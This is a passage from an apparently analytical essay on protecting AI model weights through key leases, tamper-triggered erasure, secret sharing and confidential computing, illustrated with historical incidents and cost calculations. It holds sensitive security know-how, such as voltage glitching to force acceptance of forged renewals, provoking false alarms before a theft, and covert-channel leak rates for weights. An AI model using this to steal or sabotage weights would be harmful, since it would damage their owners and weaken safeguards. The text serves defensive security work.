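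If the intruders leave the network connected, the machine keeps renewing its keys until somebody tells the server to stop. A company that takes 20 minutes to notice the break-in leaves the weights readable for up to 80 minutes.

The attacker could also slow the clock. If it runs at a tenth of its normal speed, a one-hour lease lasts ten hours, so the clock has to be inside the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their design requirements. They also describe how a voltage glitch timed to a chip's signature check can make the chip accept unsigned firmware. The same kind of glitch might make it accept a forged renewal.

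An expired lease is much easier to recover from than a permanent erasure, because the server still has the key. Once staff have checked the machine, the server can issue the key again, and reloading the 2 TB model at 5 GB/s takes about seven minutes. But every machine depends on that server, and an attacker who captures it can renew any lease. The company could instead split the wrapping key into three shares, held on servers at three sites, so that any two shares can rebuild it. One server could then fail without stopping the service, and a thief who seized one server would learn nothing about the key.

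### Vanish and the copied shares

*Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) uses split keys to make messages expire. It is meant to protect old data, such as emails stored by a provider, against accidents, attackers and legal demands.

"Vanish: Increasing Data Privacy with Self-Destructing Data" describes software that encrypted a message under a random key and split the key into ten shares, any seven of which could rebuild it. The software stored the shares at random positions in Vuze, a public network of about a million computers used mainly for BitTorrent file sharing. Vuze computers deleted stored data after eight hours, so the key disappeared without anyone giving an order. A sender who wanted more time could store the shares again.

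Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010), copied the key shares before they expired. Computers often dropped out of Vuze, so the others regularly sent copies of their data to up to 20 neighbours, including newcomers. The researchers joined under many false identities (a Sybil attack) and saved any data from their neighbours that was the right length for a key share. Each fake computer moved to a new position about every three minutes, so it could occupy 160 positions in eight hours. The researchers could then look up the key to a message after the message had supposedly expired.

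An attacker doesn't need all ten shares. If they have a probability p of catching each one, their chance of recovering the message is

P = Σ C(10, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i = 7, …, 10,

where C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i shares out of ten. This gives 17% when p is 0.5, 88% when p is 0.8, and 99.9% when p is 0.95. Vanish's designers had approximated the relationship with a straight line, which understates the success of an attacker who sees most of the network. They recommended a stricter setting that needs 45 of 50 shares. It cuts the attacker's chance to about 5% when p is 0.8, but at 0.95 the chance is still 96%.

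Wolchok and colleagues calculated that recovering 99% of Vanish messages would cost $5,900 a year in rented computing, while its designers had estimated $860,000. The designers later added defences that they said made the attack about a hundred times harder, but Wolchok and colleagues doubted that a public network could ever provide strong security for Vanish.

The shares expired on schedule, but by then strangers had copies. A private key server would prevent this attack, though users would have to trust whoever ran it, which Vanish's designers wanted to avoid. An AI company can reasonably trust its own servers, but it still has to make sure that nobody logs or backs up the keys those servers send out, because a recorded key still works after the lease ends.

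### Two crews with axes

On 23 January 1968, North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), the order to destroy secret material came immediately after the first small-arms fire. The crew had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy ten cipher machines, and used a sledgehammer, a fire axe and smaller hammers. The cipher room was too crowded for anyone to use the larger tools properly. One machine and its rotors took 15 to 20 minutes. The crew threw a few circuit boards out of a porthole but no complete machine, and they didn't start on the last machine until the North Koreans were on board.

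The documents were also hard to destroy. Smoke and poor ventilation forced the crew to move their fires out on deck. The ship's emergency plan assigned nobody to the safe that held most of the keys, and the safe's custodian didn't head there until about ten minutes after the order. The crew burned papers for about ten minutes, until gunfire wounded several men, one of them fatally. The work then nearly stopped, although another half hour passed before the North Koreans boarded. The reviewers could confirm the destruction of only three documents, which the crew had tied to a toolbox and thrown overboard. They presumed that North Korea had the rest.

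The US stopped using the captured January keys the next day and replaced those for later months before they came into use. More seriously, the ship still carried keys from November and December 1967, which the crew should already have destroyed. A country that had recorded American messages from those months could use the keys to read them.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, analysts inferred from the USS Pueblo's radio messages that the crew had destroyed most of the keys, perhaps all. Headquarters didn't learn otherwise for almost a year, until the crew was released and debriefed. A company that sends a remote erase command has the same problem if the machine can't confirm that it finished erasing.

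A history released by the U.S. Department of Defense describes the view that the military should expect to lose cipher machines occasionally and rely on keys that change daily. Changing the keys protects future messages. Model weights are more like messages an enemy has already recorded, because a new key doesn't stop a thief who has an encrypted copy and the old key from decrypting that copy.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The damaged aircraft landed at a Chinese airfield 29 minutes later, and its 24 crew members left it about 26 minutes after that. The U.S. Navy and NSA's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, which The Intercept made public with *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive.

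The crew threw out most of the cryptographic keys, two laptops and some data tapes. China captured many documents, a laptop with signal-analysis software, and a portable computer that processed data from foreign radars and weapons systems. Someone had thrown the portable computer to the floor, but when investigators repeated this in a laboratory, the drive was undamaged. The captured laptop was intact in the galley. The officer responsible for it had expected the aircraft to come down at sea and sink with its contents, because nobody had passed on the decision to land.

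Only one crew member had taken part in an airborne destruction drill. Fifteen had learned about the procedures without practising them, and eight had no training at all. They had no shredder, and their axe was a blunt hatchet about 16 inches long. Someone used the metal box of keys as a hammer until it burst open and scattered its contents, which the crew had to gather up.

The crew destroyed some things too early. They disabled their secure radios and couldn't contact their base again until after landing, and they destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists along with the secret papers.

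Investigators in a separate inquiry found no fault with the crew, according to CBS News, but recommended regular destruction drills. U.S. Navy and NSA reviewers were harsher, calling the crew's overall performance in protecting secrets poor and also blaming the commands that had sent them out untrained. They rated the damage from the lost cipher equipment as low because the U.S. had replaced nearly all the keys within 15 hours. They also wanted encryption to protect captured laptops.

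A guard who can erase one key with one button has a much easier job than either crew had. The guard still needs practice, and someone has to check that the erasure worked. The EP-3's commander assumed the destruction was complete and left without checking.

### One person or two

If one person can order an erasure, an angry employee can destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and an honest one can do the same by panicking or falling for a fraudulent phone call. Requiring two people makes all of these less likely. The device could require two signed orders. Petrie and Aarne similarly propose that it accept new rules only after enough of the designated parties approve.

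The objection to requiring two people is that intruders then need to stop only one of them. Finding a second person also takes time, and communications often fail in an emergency. On the EP-3, the officer coordinating the crew had a broken microphone and had to send a runner to the cockpit.

Having more people on duty than the order requires makes prompt erasure more likely. Suppose each authorised person answers within a minute 90% of the time, independently of the others. With one person on duty, the chance of prompt erasure is 90%. If two are on duty and both must agree, it falls to 81%. If any two out of four are enough, it rises to 99.6%. But the four aren't independent if they all work in the building intruders have taken over. Placing some of them elsewhere avoids this, but their orders then depend on the network.

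The company can avoid most of the conflict by treating recoverable and permanent erasures differently. One person could end a machine's lease, which wipes its working keys but leaves the original on the server. Destroying the last copy of the wrapping key would take two people, who could usually do it from a safe place with more time to think. RAND's irrecoverable key policy doesn't allow this compromise, so a company that follows it has to decide whether a slow erasure or a mistaken one is the greater risk.

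### When the intruder has a warrant

A tamper sensor reacts the same way to a burglar and to a police officer with a warrant, but erasing data during a lawful seizure can be a crime.

Two US federal laws are especially relevant. Section 2232 of Title 18 of the US Code applies to anyone who knowingly destroys property, or "takes any action", to prevent a lawful seizure. It covers acts before, during or after the seizure and carries up to five years in prison. Section 1519 carries up to 20 years for destroying evidence with intent to obstruct a federal investigation. Under section 2232, prosecutors don't have to show that there was an investigation or that the data was evidence of a crime (Hou, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Prosecution for Wiping Cellphone During Warrantless Customs Interrogation Highlights Risks at Border*).

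A memo for the law firm Cleary Gottlieb discusses the case of Samuel Tunick, an Atlanta activist. Border officers stopped Tunick at the city's airport in January 2025 and asked for the passcode to Tunick's phone. Prosecutors say Tunick gave them a duress code, which wiped the phone when an officer entered it. A grand jury indicted Tunick under section 2232 that November.

The case was still undecided in October 2026, when *DHS Said They Searched Man Who Wiped GrapheneOS Phone* (Cox, 2026) reported that the defence wanted the court to exclude the evidence. One of Tunick's lawyers had found only one other prosecution under the law, a drug trafficking case. *Giving Police a Duress Code Instead of a Passcode to a Phone* (Welty) describes another prosecution, of a government employee who learned she was under investigation and had a friend remove a file from her desk. She pleaded guilty, and an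 appeals court found enough evidence to support the plea.

Some online commenters think Tunick is safe because the officer entered the code. Welty doubts this because giving an officer a code that wipes the phone seems to be an action meant to prevent access.

Erasure triggered by a sensor installed years earlier is a harder case, and no court seems to have ruled on one. The wording of section 2232 suggests that the owner's purpose would matter most. A company that bought self-erasing enclosures to stop foreign spies wasn't trying to prevent a lawful seizure, and its purchasing records could help show that. But early installation isn't a complete defence, because the law also covers acts before a seizure, and an internal email about keeping prosecutors out of the servers would be very damaging.

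Staff face more legal risk once officers arrive. Pressing the erase button would probably count as an act, and so might telling the server to stop renewing a lease. If the lease runs out because officers unplugged the machine, nobody at the company has acted, but prosecutors might still ask why an employee who knew about the countdown kept quiet. The safest course is probably to warn the officers immediately and offer to preserve the data.

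A lease is also easier to defend in court than a permanent erasure, provided the server keeps the key. The seized machine becomes unreadable, but the company can still decrypt the data if a judge orders it to. Refusing to unlock a device is legally different from wiping it. Hou and colleagues report that most courts that have considered the question treat revealing a passcode as testimony, so the constitutional right against self-incrimination probably protects a person who refuses. Companies don't have that right, so a court can order them to hand over keys they still hold.

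State law may apply even earlier in an investigation. Welty concludes that a North Carolina driver who gives an officer a duress code during a traffic stop is probably committing a crime, even if the officer had no right to search the phone without permission. Destroying evidence is a felony there. Obstruction of justice is a separate offence, and Welty reads the state's cases as applying it from the start of an investigation, before a warrant is issued. In 2025 a North Carolina court described obstruction as acting "to stymie law enforcement's progress". An employee who erased a model after hearing about an investigation could therefore be breaking state law long before officers reached the data centre.

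## False triggers and recovery

Sensors sometimes trigger an erasure when nobody has broken in. In 2009 the voltage dropped at D-Trust, a company that ran part of the certificate system for Germany's planned electronic health card. The drop set off the tamper response in one of its hardware security modules, which deleted its contents, including the root key on which every certificate in the system depends. Matthias Merx, the firm's managing director, said this occasionally happens, according to a news report quoted on the blog jmason.ie (2009).

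Gutmann (2009), in *HSM outage causes root CA key loss*, pointed out that the loss left nobody able to sign new certificates or revoke old ones. The damage was small because the system was still in testing and only a few hundred test cards depended on the key (Kelm, 2009, in the same mailing-list thread). The operators could create a new root key and issue new cards. A company that lost the only wrapping key to its model weights would be worse off, because a new key can't decrypt data encrypted with the old one.

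### Batteries, weather and repairs

A flat battery is the most predictable cause of a false trigger. Thales' *Tamper Events*, from the manual for one family of HSMs, lists several events that erase the users' keys only if the owner has chosen that setting, but removing or draining the battery always erases them. The module warns its owner when the battery falls below 2.75 volts and halts below 2.5 volts, according to Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes*, but the firmware that checks the voltage doesn't run while the module is switched off in storage. Entrust, another manufacturer, guarantees only three years of battery life, in use or in storage, according to its *Physical security of the HSM*.

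The Thales module has temperature limits similar to those of IBM's coprocessor. It resets itself outside −2 to 80 °C and registers a serious ("hard") tamper above 88 °C or below −40 °C. Its battery keeps the sensors working in storage, so a cold warehouse can trigger a response weeks before the owner switches the module on. By then the module may be warm again, with a log entry as the only record of what happened. That entry may not identify the cause, since Thales has alarm codes for tampers of "indeterminate cause".

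Ordinary maintenance can also trigger tamper detection. The Thales module treats opening the server's case or removing the card as tampering. In two of Entrust's models, the backup batteries are in the same tray as the fans. A technician who disconnects the mains to replace the tray has one hour to fit the new one before the module registers a tamper event. If the technician puts the module on standby instead, there is no time limit.

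Faults inside the module have similar effects. Thales counts the failure of the tamper circuit's clock as a hard tamper, and a checksum error in the key that encrypts the users' keys makes all the users' keys unusable. Entrust's *Physical Security* lists sensor failure as a tamper event that erases unprotected secrets. This is reasonable because an intruder might have broken the sensor deliberately, but it makes each added sensor another part whose failure can destroy the key.

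HSMs are less sensitive to vibration than payment terminals, which people carry around and drop. Entrust says that moving or shaking its network module doesn't trigger its tamper response. Stripe's *What happens if my Terminal card reader is tampered with?* warns that shaking, dropping or wetting a reader can lock it permanently. For Ingenico terminals, MyTime's *Ingenico* lists falls of more than four feet, liquid from careless cleaning, and foreign objects in the card slot as triggers. WizarPOS's *Learning Tampered Events* says that a WizarPOS terminal permanently deletes its payment keys after a damaging fall, and that the owner has to contact the manufacturer to recover the terminal.

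Better software could prevent some false triggers. A card-reader patent on uspto.report describes a monitor that tracks its voltage readings over time and identifies changes caused by temperature, humidity or pressure. But an attacker might avoid detection by changing the readings slowly enough to resemble these environmental effects.

### How often does it happen?

There seem to be no public figures for how often any of these devices triggers by mistake. Eftpos Central, a payment-terminal dealer, says tamper events don't usually mean someone tried to break in and many are accidents, but it gives no numbers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes infrequent false positives a design goal for AI accelerators without saying how infrequent.

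A low rate is also hard to prove. Suppose a manufacturer says that its enclosures have at most one false trigger per 1,000 years of operation. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 enclosure-years would be

e⁻³ ≈ 5%.

The manufacturer therefore needs about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false trigger, such as 1,000 enclosures running for three years, to support the claim with 95% confidence. Small fleets can't provide that much data. For example, four modules that ran for five years without a false trigger would rule out only rates higher than about one per module every seven years. The ten-day test of anti-tamper radio doesn't help estimate the rate either, because the researchers set the alarm threshold so that there would be no false alarms.

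### Ten false triggers a year

One false trigger per 1,000 years sounds very good for a single enclosure. A company with 10,000 of them would have

10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 false triggers a year.

Over a 90-day training run it should expect 10 × 90/365 ≈ 2.5. If the triggers are independent of each other, the chance of having none is

e⁻²·⁴⁷ ≈ 8.5%.

If a single false trigger spoiled the run, the company would probably have to start again several times. For a 95% chance of finishing without one, each enclosure would have to average about 48,000 years between false triggers. To confirm that rate, the company would have to operate all 10,000 enclosures for more than 14 years without a false trigger.

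A false trigger needn't spoil a training run, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, and can restart from the latest one. If each false trigger sets the run back an hour, the expected loss is about two and a half hours out of 2,160, or 0.1%. But developers can restart only if somebody outside the erased enclosure still has the key to the checkpoint.

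False triggers also make it hard to know what an alarm means. Suppose that real attacks come at a rate of 1 per 100,000 enclosure-years and the sensors detect 95% of them. The fleet of 10,000 then has

10,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.95 = 0.095 real alarms a year,

against ten false ones. Only 0.095 ÷ 10.095, or 0.94% of alarms, are real. The result depends heavily on the false-trigger rate:

| Years between false triggers, per enclosure | False triggers a year in the fleet | Chance of 90 days without one | Share of alarms that are real |
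|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 78% | 8.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 98% | 49% |

The attack rate is a guess, and the risk varies because spies would choose the most valuable model and perhaps the week before its release. Other evidence can quickly change the estimated probability of an attack. If cameras show an unexpected person near the rack in 90% of real attacks but only 0.1% of false alarms, seeing such a person multiplies the odds of an attack by 900, which raises the probability from 0.94% to about 90%.

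### When an alarm should erase

Whether a device should erase anything automatically depends on how much harm would come from erasing data after a false alarm, compared with failing to erase it during a real breach. A fleet owner can't rule out automatic erasure just because 99 alarms in 100 are false.

Let p be the probability that the breach is real, E the cost of a needless erasure, and T the cost of a theft. Erasing is a mistake if there is no breach, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × E. Doing nothing is a mistake if there is one, at an expected cost of p × T. The device should erase when

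p × T > (1 − p) × E, which is the same as p > E ÷ (E + T).

Suppose a theft would cost $1 billion and the enclosure has the only key to a model that cost $100 million to train. The threshold is

100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

An alarm with a 0.94% chance of being real falls well short of the threshold for erasing. If the owner has a backup, so that a needless erasure costs $100,000 in lost computing and staff time, the threshold drops to 0.01%, and the same alarm easily justifies erasing. At these odds, automatic erasure makes sense whenever a needless erasure costs less than about $9.5 million.

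The rule assumes that erasure always works. If it stops only half of thefts, the owner should halve T. The owner also loses the data in a real breach, so T should include only the harm that theft would add to that loss. T is also the hardest number to estimate. Much of the harm from a stolen frontier model might fall on victims of its misuse, and a company that counted only its own losses would set its threshold too high.

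The same reasoning helps explain why ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, made the unusual choice to replace its HSMs certified to level 4 with a level 3 device from Thales. For years, it had used the level 4 HSMs to store the key that anchors the digital signatures of the whole domain name system. ICANN explained the move in *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024). It believed the main difference was that a level 4 device monitors for tampering even when switched off, which can make its battery a single point of failure. ICANN also said it would respond to a break-in in the same way with either device.

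In a public exchange published by ICANN (2024), a critic asked why ICANN had chosen this device when other models could erase the key that encrypts their contents.

ICANN's decision is a poor precedent for model weights because an AI company can't make a stolen model stop working. The owner of a stolen signing key can limit T by replacing the key and telling everyone to stop trusting the old one.

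### Locking before erasing

A device can respond to an alarm without destroying its contents. By default, the Thales module locks itself after most tamper events, and its security officer can unlock it after finding the cause. The owner can set it to erase the users' keys instead. If the owner turns off both responses, which Thales advises against, the module only sends a warning.

Thales' hardware security modules can recover from some false triggers because they use separate layers of encryption. When a module detects tampering, it destroys a key that encrypts almost all its contents, but it can recover that key at the next restart. If the key-encryption key underneath is destroyed, the owner has to restore from a backup, according to Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*. The recoverable layer probably gives weaker protection against someone who gets inside the module, because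 whatever is needed to recover the key must still be available to the module.

A better first step for an accelerator would be to treat its key lease as expired and wipe its working copy of the model, because an intruder with a probe already on the circuit board could read a key that was only locked.

Each step can have its own threshold. If reloading the model costs $1,000 and a theft would cost $1 billion, the device should wipe its working copy once the chance of a breach reaches one in a million. Destroying the last copy of the wrapping key would cost $100 million, so it should require much stronger evidence. The device can therefore wipe the working copy automatically after a single sensor reading and leave people to decide whether to destroy the key.

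### Two sensors out of three

More sensors can reduce false triggers if the device waits for two of them to agree. Suppose each of three sensors detects 95% of intrusions, independently of the others. The chance that at least two react is

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 99.3%.

Requiring two of three sensors to raise an alarm at the same time makes false triggers far rarer than with one sensor alone. Suppose each sensor gives one false alarm a year, lasting a minute. Alarms from two particular sensors overlap by chance only if one starts within a minute before or after the other, which is a two-minute window. With three possible pairs of sensors and 525,600 minutes in a year, this gives about 6 ÷ 525,600 false triggers a year, or one every 88,000 years.

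| Rule | Intrusions detected | False triggers, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 1 a year |
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 3 a year |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 1 in about 88,000 years |
| All three | 85.7% | Practically never |

For a vote to work, all three sensors must be able to detect the same intrusion. Two meshes and a radio sensor could vote on whether someone is drilling, but a thermometer couldn't, because a hole doesn't change the temperature.

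The calculation fails when one cause affects several sensors. If a room's cooling fails once every 50 years and the heat disturbs all three sensors, the enclosure has a false trigger at least once every 50 years, and voting can't lower that rate. Across 10,000 enclosures, cooling failures would cause an average of 200 false triggers a year. These would come in batches because every enclosure in a room overheats at once.

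An average of ten false triggers a year could mean ten separate accidents each year, or one accident per century that erases 1,000 enclosures at once. The chance of an undisturbed 90-day run is 8.5% in the first case and 99.8% in the second, but the rare accident erases a tenth of the fleet. The company needs enough capacity to restore 1,000 machines together, and it must keep its backup keys in a different room from the machines.

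ICANN faced a version of this problem with the batteries in its four identical HSMs, two on each coast of the United States, all in use since 2010. The batteries had an expected life of ten years and a five-year warranty. ICANN's *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* (2015) noted that because the modules were about the same age, their batteries could all fail around the same time. ICANN planned to replace the modules after five years and arranged for the new ones to have different manufacturing dates and batteries from different production runs. An AI company that buys thousands of enclosures at once could do the same, or at least stagger its battery replacements.

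Voting also helps an attacker who can disable a sensor without setting it off. Both remaining sensors must then react, so detection falls to 0.95² ≈ 90%. If one sensor were enough, detection would still be 99.75%. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favors sensors that can each trigger the response alone. A designer could combine the two rules by letting any one sensor wipe the working copy but requiring two before the device destroys anything permanently.

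### Splitting the key among several holders

Recovery requires a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to get the wrapping key. The owner can keep as many encrypted copies as they like without revealing anything, but every complete copy of the key is another target for a thief.

Splitting the key reduces this problem. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point doesn't. To let any two of three people rebuild a secret s, the owner picks a random slope a and gives person number x the value

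share = (s + a × x) mod q,

where q is a large prime number and "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. Take a tiny example with s = 7, a = 5 and q = 11. The shares are 1, 6 and 0. Someone with the first two shares can subtract them to get the slope, 6 − 1 = 5, and then work back to the secret, 1 − 5 = −4, which is the same as 7 when counting in elevens. Someone with only one share learns nothing, because every possible secret fits it with some slope. Using a curve instead of a line raises the number of shares required.

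Suppose each holder has a 1% chance in a given year of losing what they hold, and a separate 1% chance of having it stolen:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1% | 1% |
| Three complete copies | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any 2 of 3 shares | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Any 3 of 7 shares | Under 0.000001% | 0.003% |
| Any 5 of 7 shares | 0.003% | Under 0.000001% |

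Three complete copies almost rule out accidental loss, but they triple the risk of theft. Splitting the secret into shares reduces both risks, and the owner can favour protection against one or the other by changing the number of shares required. ICANN splits its credentials this way, requiring three of the seven officers at a site for normal operations and five of seven separate holders for disaster recovery.

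The extra safety has to be worth the extra exposure. Take the $100 million model again, in an enclosure with one false trigger per 1,000 years. Accidental erasure costs its owner an average of

$100 million ÷ 1,000 = $100,000 a year.

If a second complete copy of the key had a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of leading to the $1 billion theft, it would add $1 million a year in expected losses, ten times what it saved. A backup would be worthwhile on these grounds only if its yearly risk of theft stayed below one in 10,000. In the table, a backup that needs three of five shares to rebuild the key meets that target, but one that needs two of three doesn't. A backup also protects against fire and broken hardware, which would justify somewhat more risk.

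These figures assume that the holders are independent, which is often wrong. Five employees in one country can all receive the same court order, and five shares stored with the same cloud company can leak through the same flaw. ICANN's new modules have also made its officers less independent, since their credentials are now identical at both sites. ICANN considers this acceptable because each officer still has a key to a safe-deposit box at only one site. A split key is also complete in one place for a while when its holders rebuild it.

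If thieves collect enough shares, they control the key. Entrust's *Security Incident and Response* tells owners who lose enough of their access cards to revoke the keys, erase the encrypted key copies from backups, and create new keys. This helps protect model weights only if the thieves haven't already copied the encrypted file.

### Getting the key back

Schiller (2009), replying to Gutmann about the German failure, described a more careful arrangement for a certificate system used by American universities. The operators generated the root key outside any HSM, loaded it into two of them, and split it across five CDs held by five people. Any three discs could rebuild it. Each disc held thousands of copies of its share, which was tiny, and the source code of the program needed to combine the shares. Nobody had recently checked whether the discs still worked, and Schiller thought it was probably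 time to do so.

Schiller also warned that an organisation with its only key inside an HSM depends entirely on the manufacturer. ICANN learned in 2023 that the maker of its HSMs would stop producing them and had no replacement planned. The modules couldn't export the key to another manufacturer's devices, so ICANN had to create a new key, which it did in April 2024, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. The new key took over on 11 October 2026. The change finished on schedule, but ICANN was still assessing reports that it had affected some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, Japan's domain registry. An AI company in this position would have to move its data keys to a new wrapping key while the old modules still worked.

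A backup can also fail because of the rules for using it. On the evening of Friday 10 September 2010, a fault related to an HSM driver crashed the signing system at Nominet, which runs the .uk domain. Staff could restart it only with a security officer present (Arends, 2010, *Key Roll issue*). The existing signatures were good for two weeks, so staff waited until Saturday afternoon, then switched to a standby system that didn't need an officer.

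The standby turned out to be signing with an older key because its software had been unable to overwrite its configuration file. Computers elsewhere on the internet could keep the newer key in memory for up to 48 hours, and those that still had it couldn't verify the standby's signatures. Nominet's checks had missed the problem because none of them tested whether the file could be overwritten.

Nominet then dropped the rule that an officer must attend a restart. *uk DNSSEC Status* advises against locking HSMs on reboot because the extra security adds complexity. By 2016, Nominet had stopped using HSMs for this work and kept its keys on an encrypted disk partition under a split password (Carr, 2018, *How we made DNSSEC simple(r)*). No key was erased in 2010, but the difficult recovery contributed to the removal of a safeguard. A company whose enclosures trigger by mistake ten times a year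 should expect its engineers to ask for safeguards to be removed too.

Regular drills would reveal many of these problems. The company could deliberately erase one enclosure every few months, have the holders rebuild its key, and time how long the model takes to run again. That would also give the company a measured value for E.

### Setting off the erasure on purpose

An attacker who can't steal the weights may still be able to destroy them, especially if an erasure is easy to trigger. Some Thales appliances have a button on the back that erases the users' keys, and Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* notes that the owner then has to restore them from a backup. According to the related alarm documentation, the command works even when the module is switched off, because the tamper chip stores it until the next start. This is useful in an emergency, but anyone who can reach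 the back of the rack for a second can also erase the keys.

An attacker elsewhere in the building could cause a false trigger by turning off the cooling, and one with network access might not need to enter the building. According to a tutorial on DEV Community, unauthorised login attempts can make a cloud HSM erase itself, and Amazon can't recover the keys. The tutorial is a weak source, but the danger is plausible for any device that treats repeated wrong passwords as an attack. Limiting who can connect to the login page removes most of that danger. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises a similar concern about the processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, since an attacker who took control of one processor might use it to sabotage others.

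A ransomware gang encrypts the victim's files and sells the victim the key, but after a successful zeroization nobody has the key. An attacker who threatens to trigger erasures therefore has to demand payment beforehand, perhaps after wiping one enclosure to show that the threat is real. The owner has no financial reason to pay more than the erasures would cost, and paying doesn't stop the attacker from returning. Working backups would remove most of the attacker's leverage if they cut the cost of a needless erasure from, say, $100 million to $100,000.

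A thief could prepare a theft by causing false alarms. If an enclosure goes off every night for two weeks without any sign of an intruder, staff will be tempted to raise its threshold or disconnect a sensor, and the thief can then break in. Staff should therefore treat a sudden cluster of false alarms as a possible attack and move the weights off the affected machine until they find the cause.

The thief might also want the owner to start a recovery. The holders of the key shares then have to take them out of their separate safes and transport them, or connect to the same system. An insider who watches one recovery could learn who the holders are and where the rebuilt key goes. To limit this risk, the holders could rebuild the key only inside another sealed module at a different site. That module would then send the replacement machine a newly wrapped data key. The owner should also find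 out what triggered the original enclosure before putting a key back into it.

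## Use in AI data centres

A company can protect weights on a drive, in a backup or in shipment by encrypting them with a key that it can erase. Erasing the key no longer protects the weights once an accelerator has loaded them, because the accelerator needs them unencrypted. A data centre that runs a model holds both encrypted and unencrypted copies, often in the same room.

### From training to accelerator memory

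Suppose the one-trillion-weight model has just finished training on ordinary servers, where its weights are unencrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how to move the weights to the machines that will serve the model. The developer first encrypts the weights. If the model is especially dangerous, the developer should then destroy the unencrypted copies, which would be easier to steal. Nobody is breaking in at this point, so staff have time to check every server, checkpoint and backup for copies.

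The encrypted file can go into ordinary cloud storage. Its wrapping key stays in a key management service, which decrypts data keys only for programs that meet the owner's rules. A server that needs the model gets it in four steps:

1. The server fetches the encrypted weights and starts a small, audited program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of its processor.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs a report containing it, which is called attestation. The report also includes a temporary public key that the program has just created.
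3. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it unwraps the data key and encrypts it under the temporary public key, so that only this program can read it.
4. The program decrypts the weights, and the accelerator loads them.

Until step 3, the owner can keep the weights unreadable by refusing to release the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of particularly risky models keep the key service disconnected except when a server has to load the weights. After step 4, disconnecting the key service doesn't affect servers that already have the key. A trigger, such as a sensor or an expired lease, has to start an erasure on each of them.

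The location of the key service matters too. If it runs in the same cloud account as the storage, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the rules and give themselves access. Running it on the company's own hardware avoids this but requires a secure connection to the cloud. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring this third option. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, though, so the key would have to stay in the memory of a continuously running program. A power cut would then destroy the key just as a tamper response would, so the owner would need a second program holding the key elsewhere.

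The weights also have to move from the server's main processor to the accelerator. In one arrangement, a TEE on the main processor decrypts them and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so an attacker can get them by compromising either device. In the other, only the accelerator can decrypt them, and the rest of the server handles only ciphertext. Thiergart and colleagues require the second arrangement in their draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5). With this arrangement, the server's main memory doesn't need emergency erasure.

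The accelerator's own memory stays on that list because homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, is still too slow for large models.

### Moving a model on drives

The draft standard puts the most sensitive models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks each in a single building. A hardware limit on outgoing data makes it too slow to copy a model out. The limit also prevents the owner from sending the model to another site over the network, so Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit.

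Shipping encrypted drives weakens the protection that the limit provides. At one megabit per second, an insider would need about six months to send out 2 TB, but a 256-bit key takes

256 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second ≈ 0.26 milliseconds.

Anyone who has stolen or copied the drives needs only the key, which is too small for the limit to stop. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts slow leaks on similar grounds. It calculates that a hidden channel carrying 5 kilobits per second would take over three years to leak a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. At that rate, the 2 TB model would take about a century to leak, and its key about a twentieth of a second.

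The sender can deal with this by keeping the key out of the shipment. It encrypts the model under a new data key for each trip, and releases that key to the receiving hardware only after the drives arrive and the hardware proves its identity by attestation. If the crate disappears, the sender destroys the key for that trip. The sender still has the model, so after a false alarm it only has to ship the model again. The drives need no battery, sensor or destructive charge, and a courier can treat them like any other cargo.

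Training a model across several sites would take many such trips, because the sites regularly have to combine their updates to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues mention, as a speculative example, exchanging these updates once a day on physical media, though they aren't sure that training this way is feasible at all. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, an uncompressed update is another 2 TB, and each site would send out about 365 shipments a year. If every shipment used the same key, one leak of that key would expose a year of training.

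### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing means running a program in a TEE and using attestation to prove which program it is. On Nvidia's chips, hardware firewalls keep the server's operating system and the cloud company's administrators out of a protected region of GPU memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the weights are encrypted while they cross the connection from the main processor, and that the GPU decrypts them when it loads them into that region. Inside the region, access control protects the weights, so the common description of confidential computing as encrypting data in use is only partly true of accelerators.

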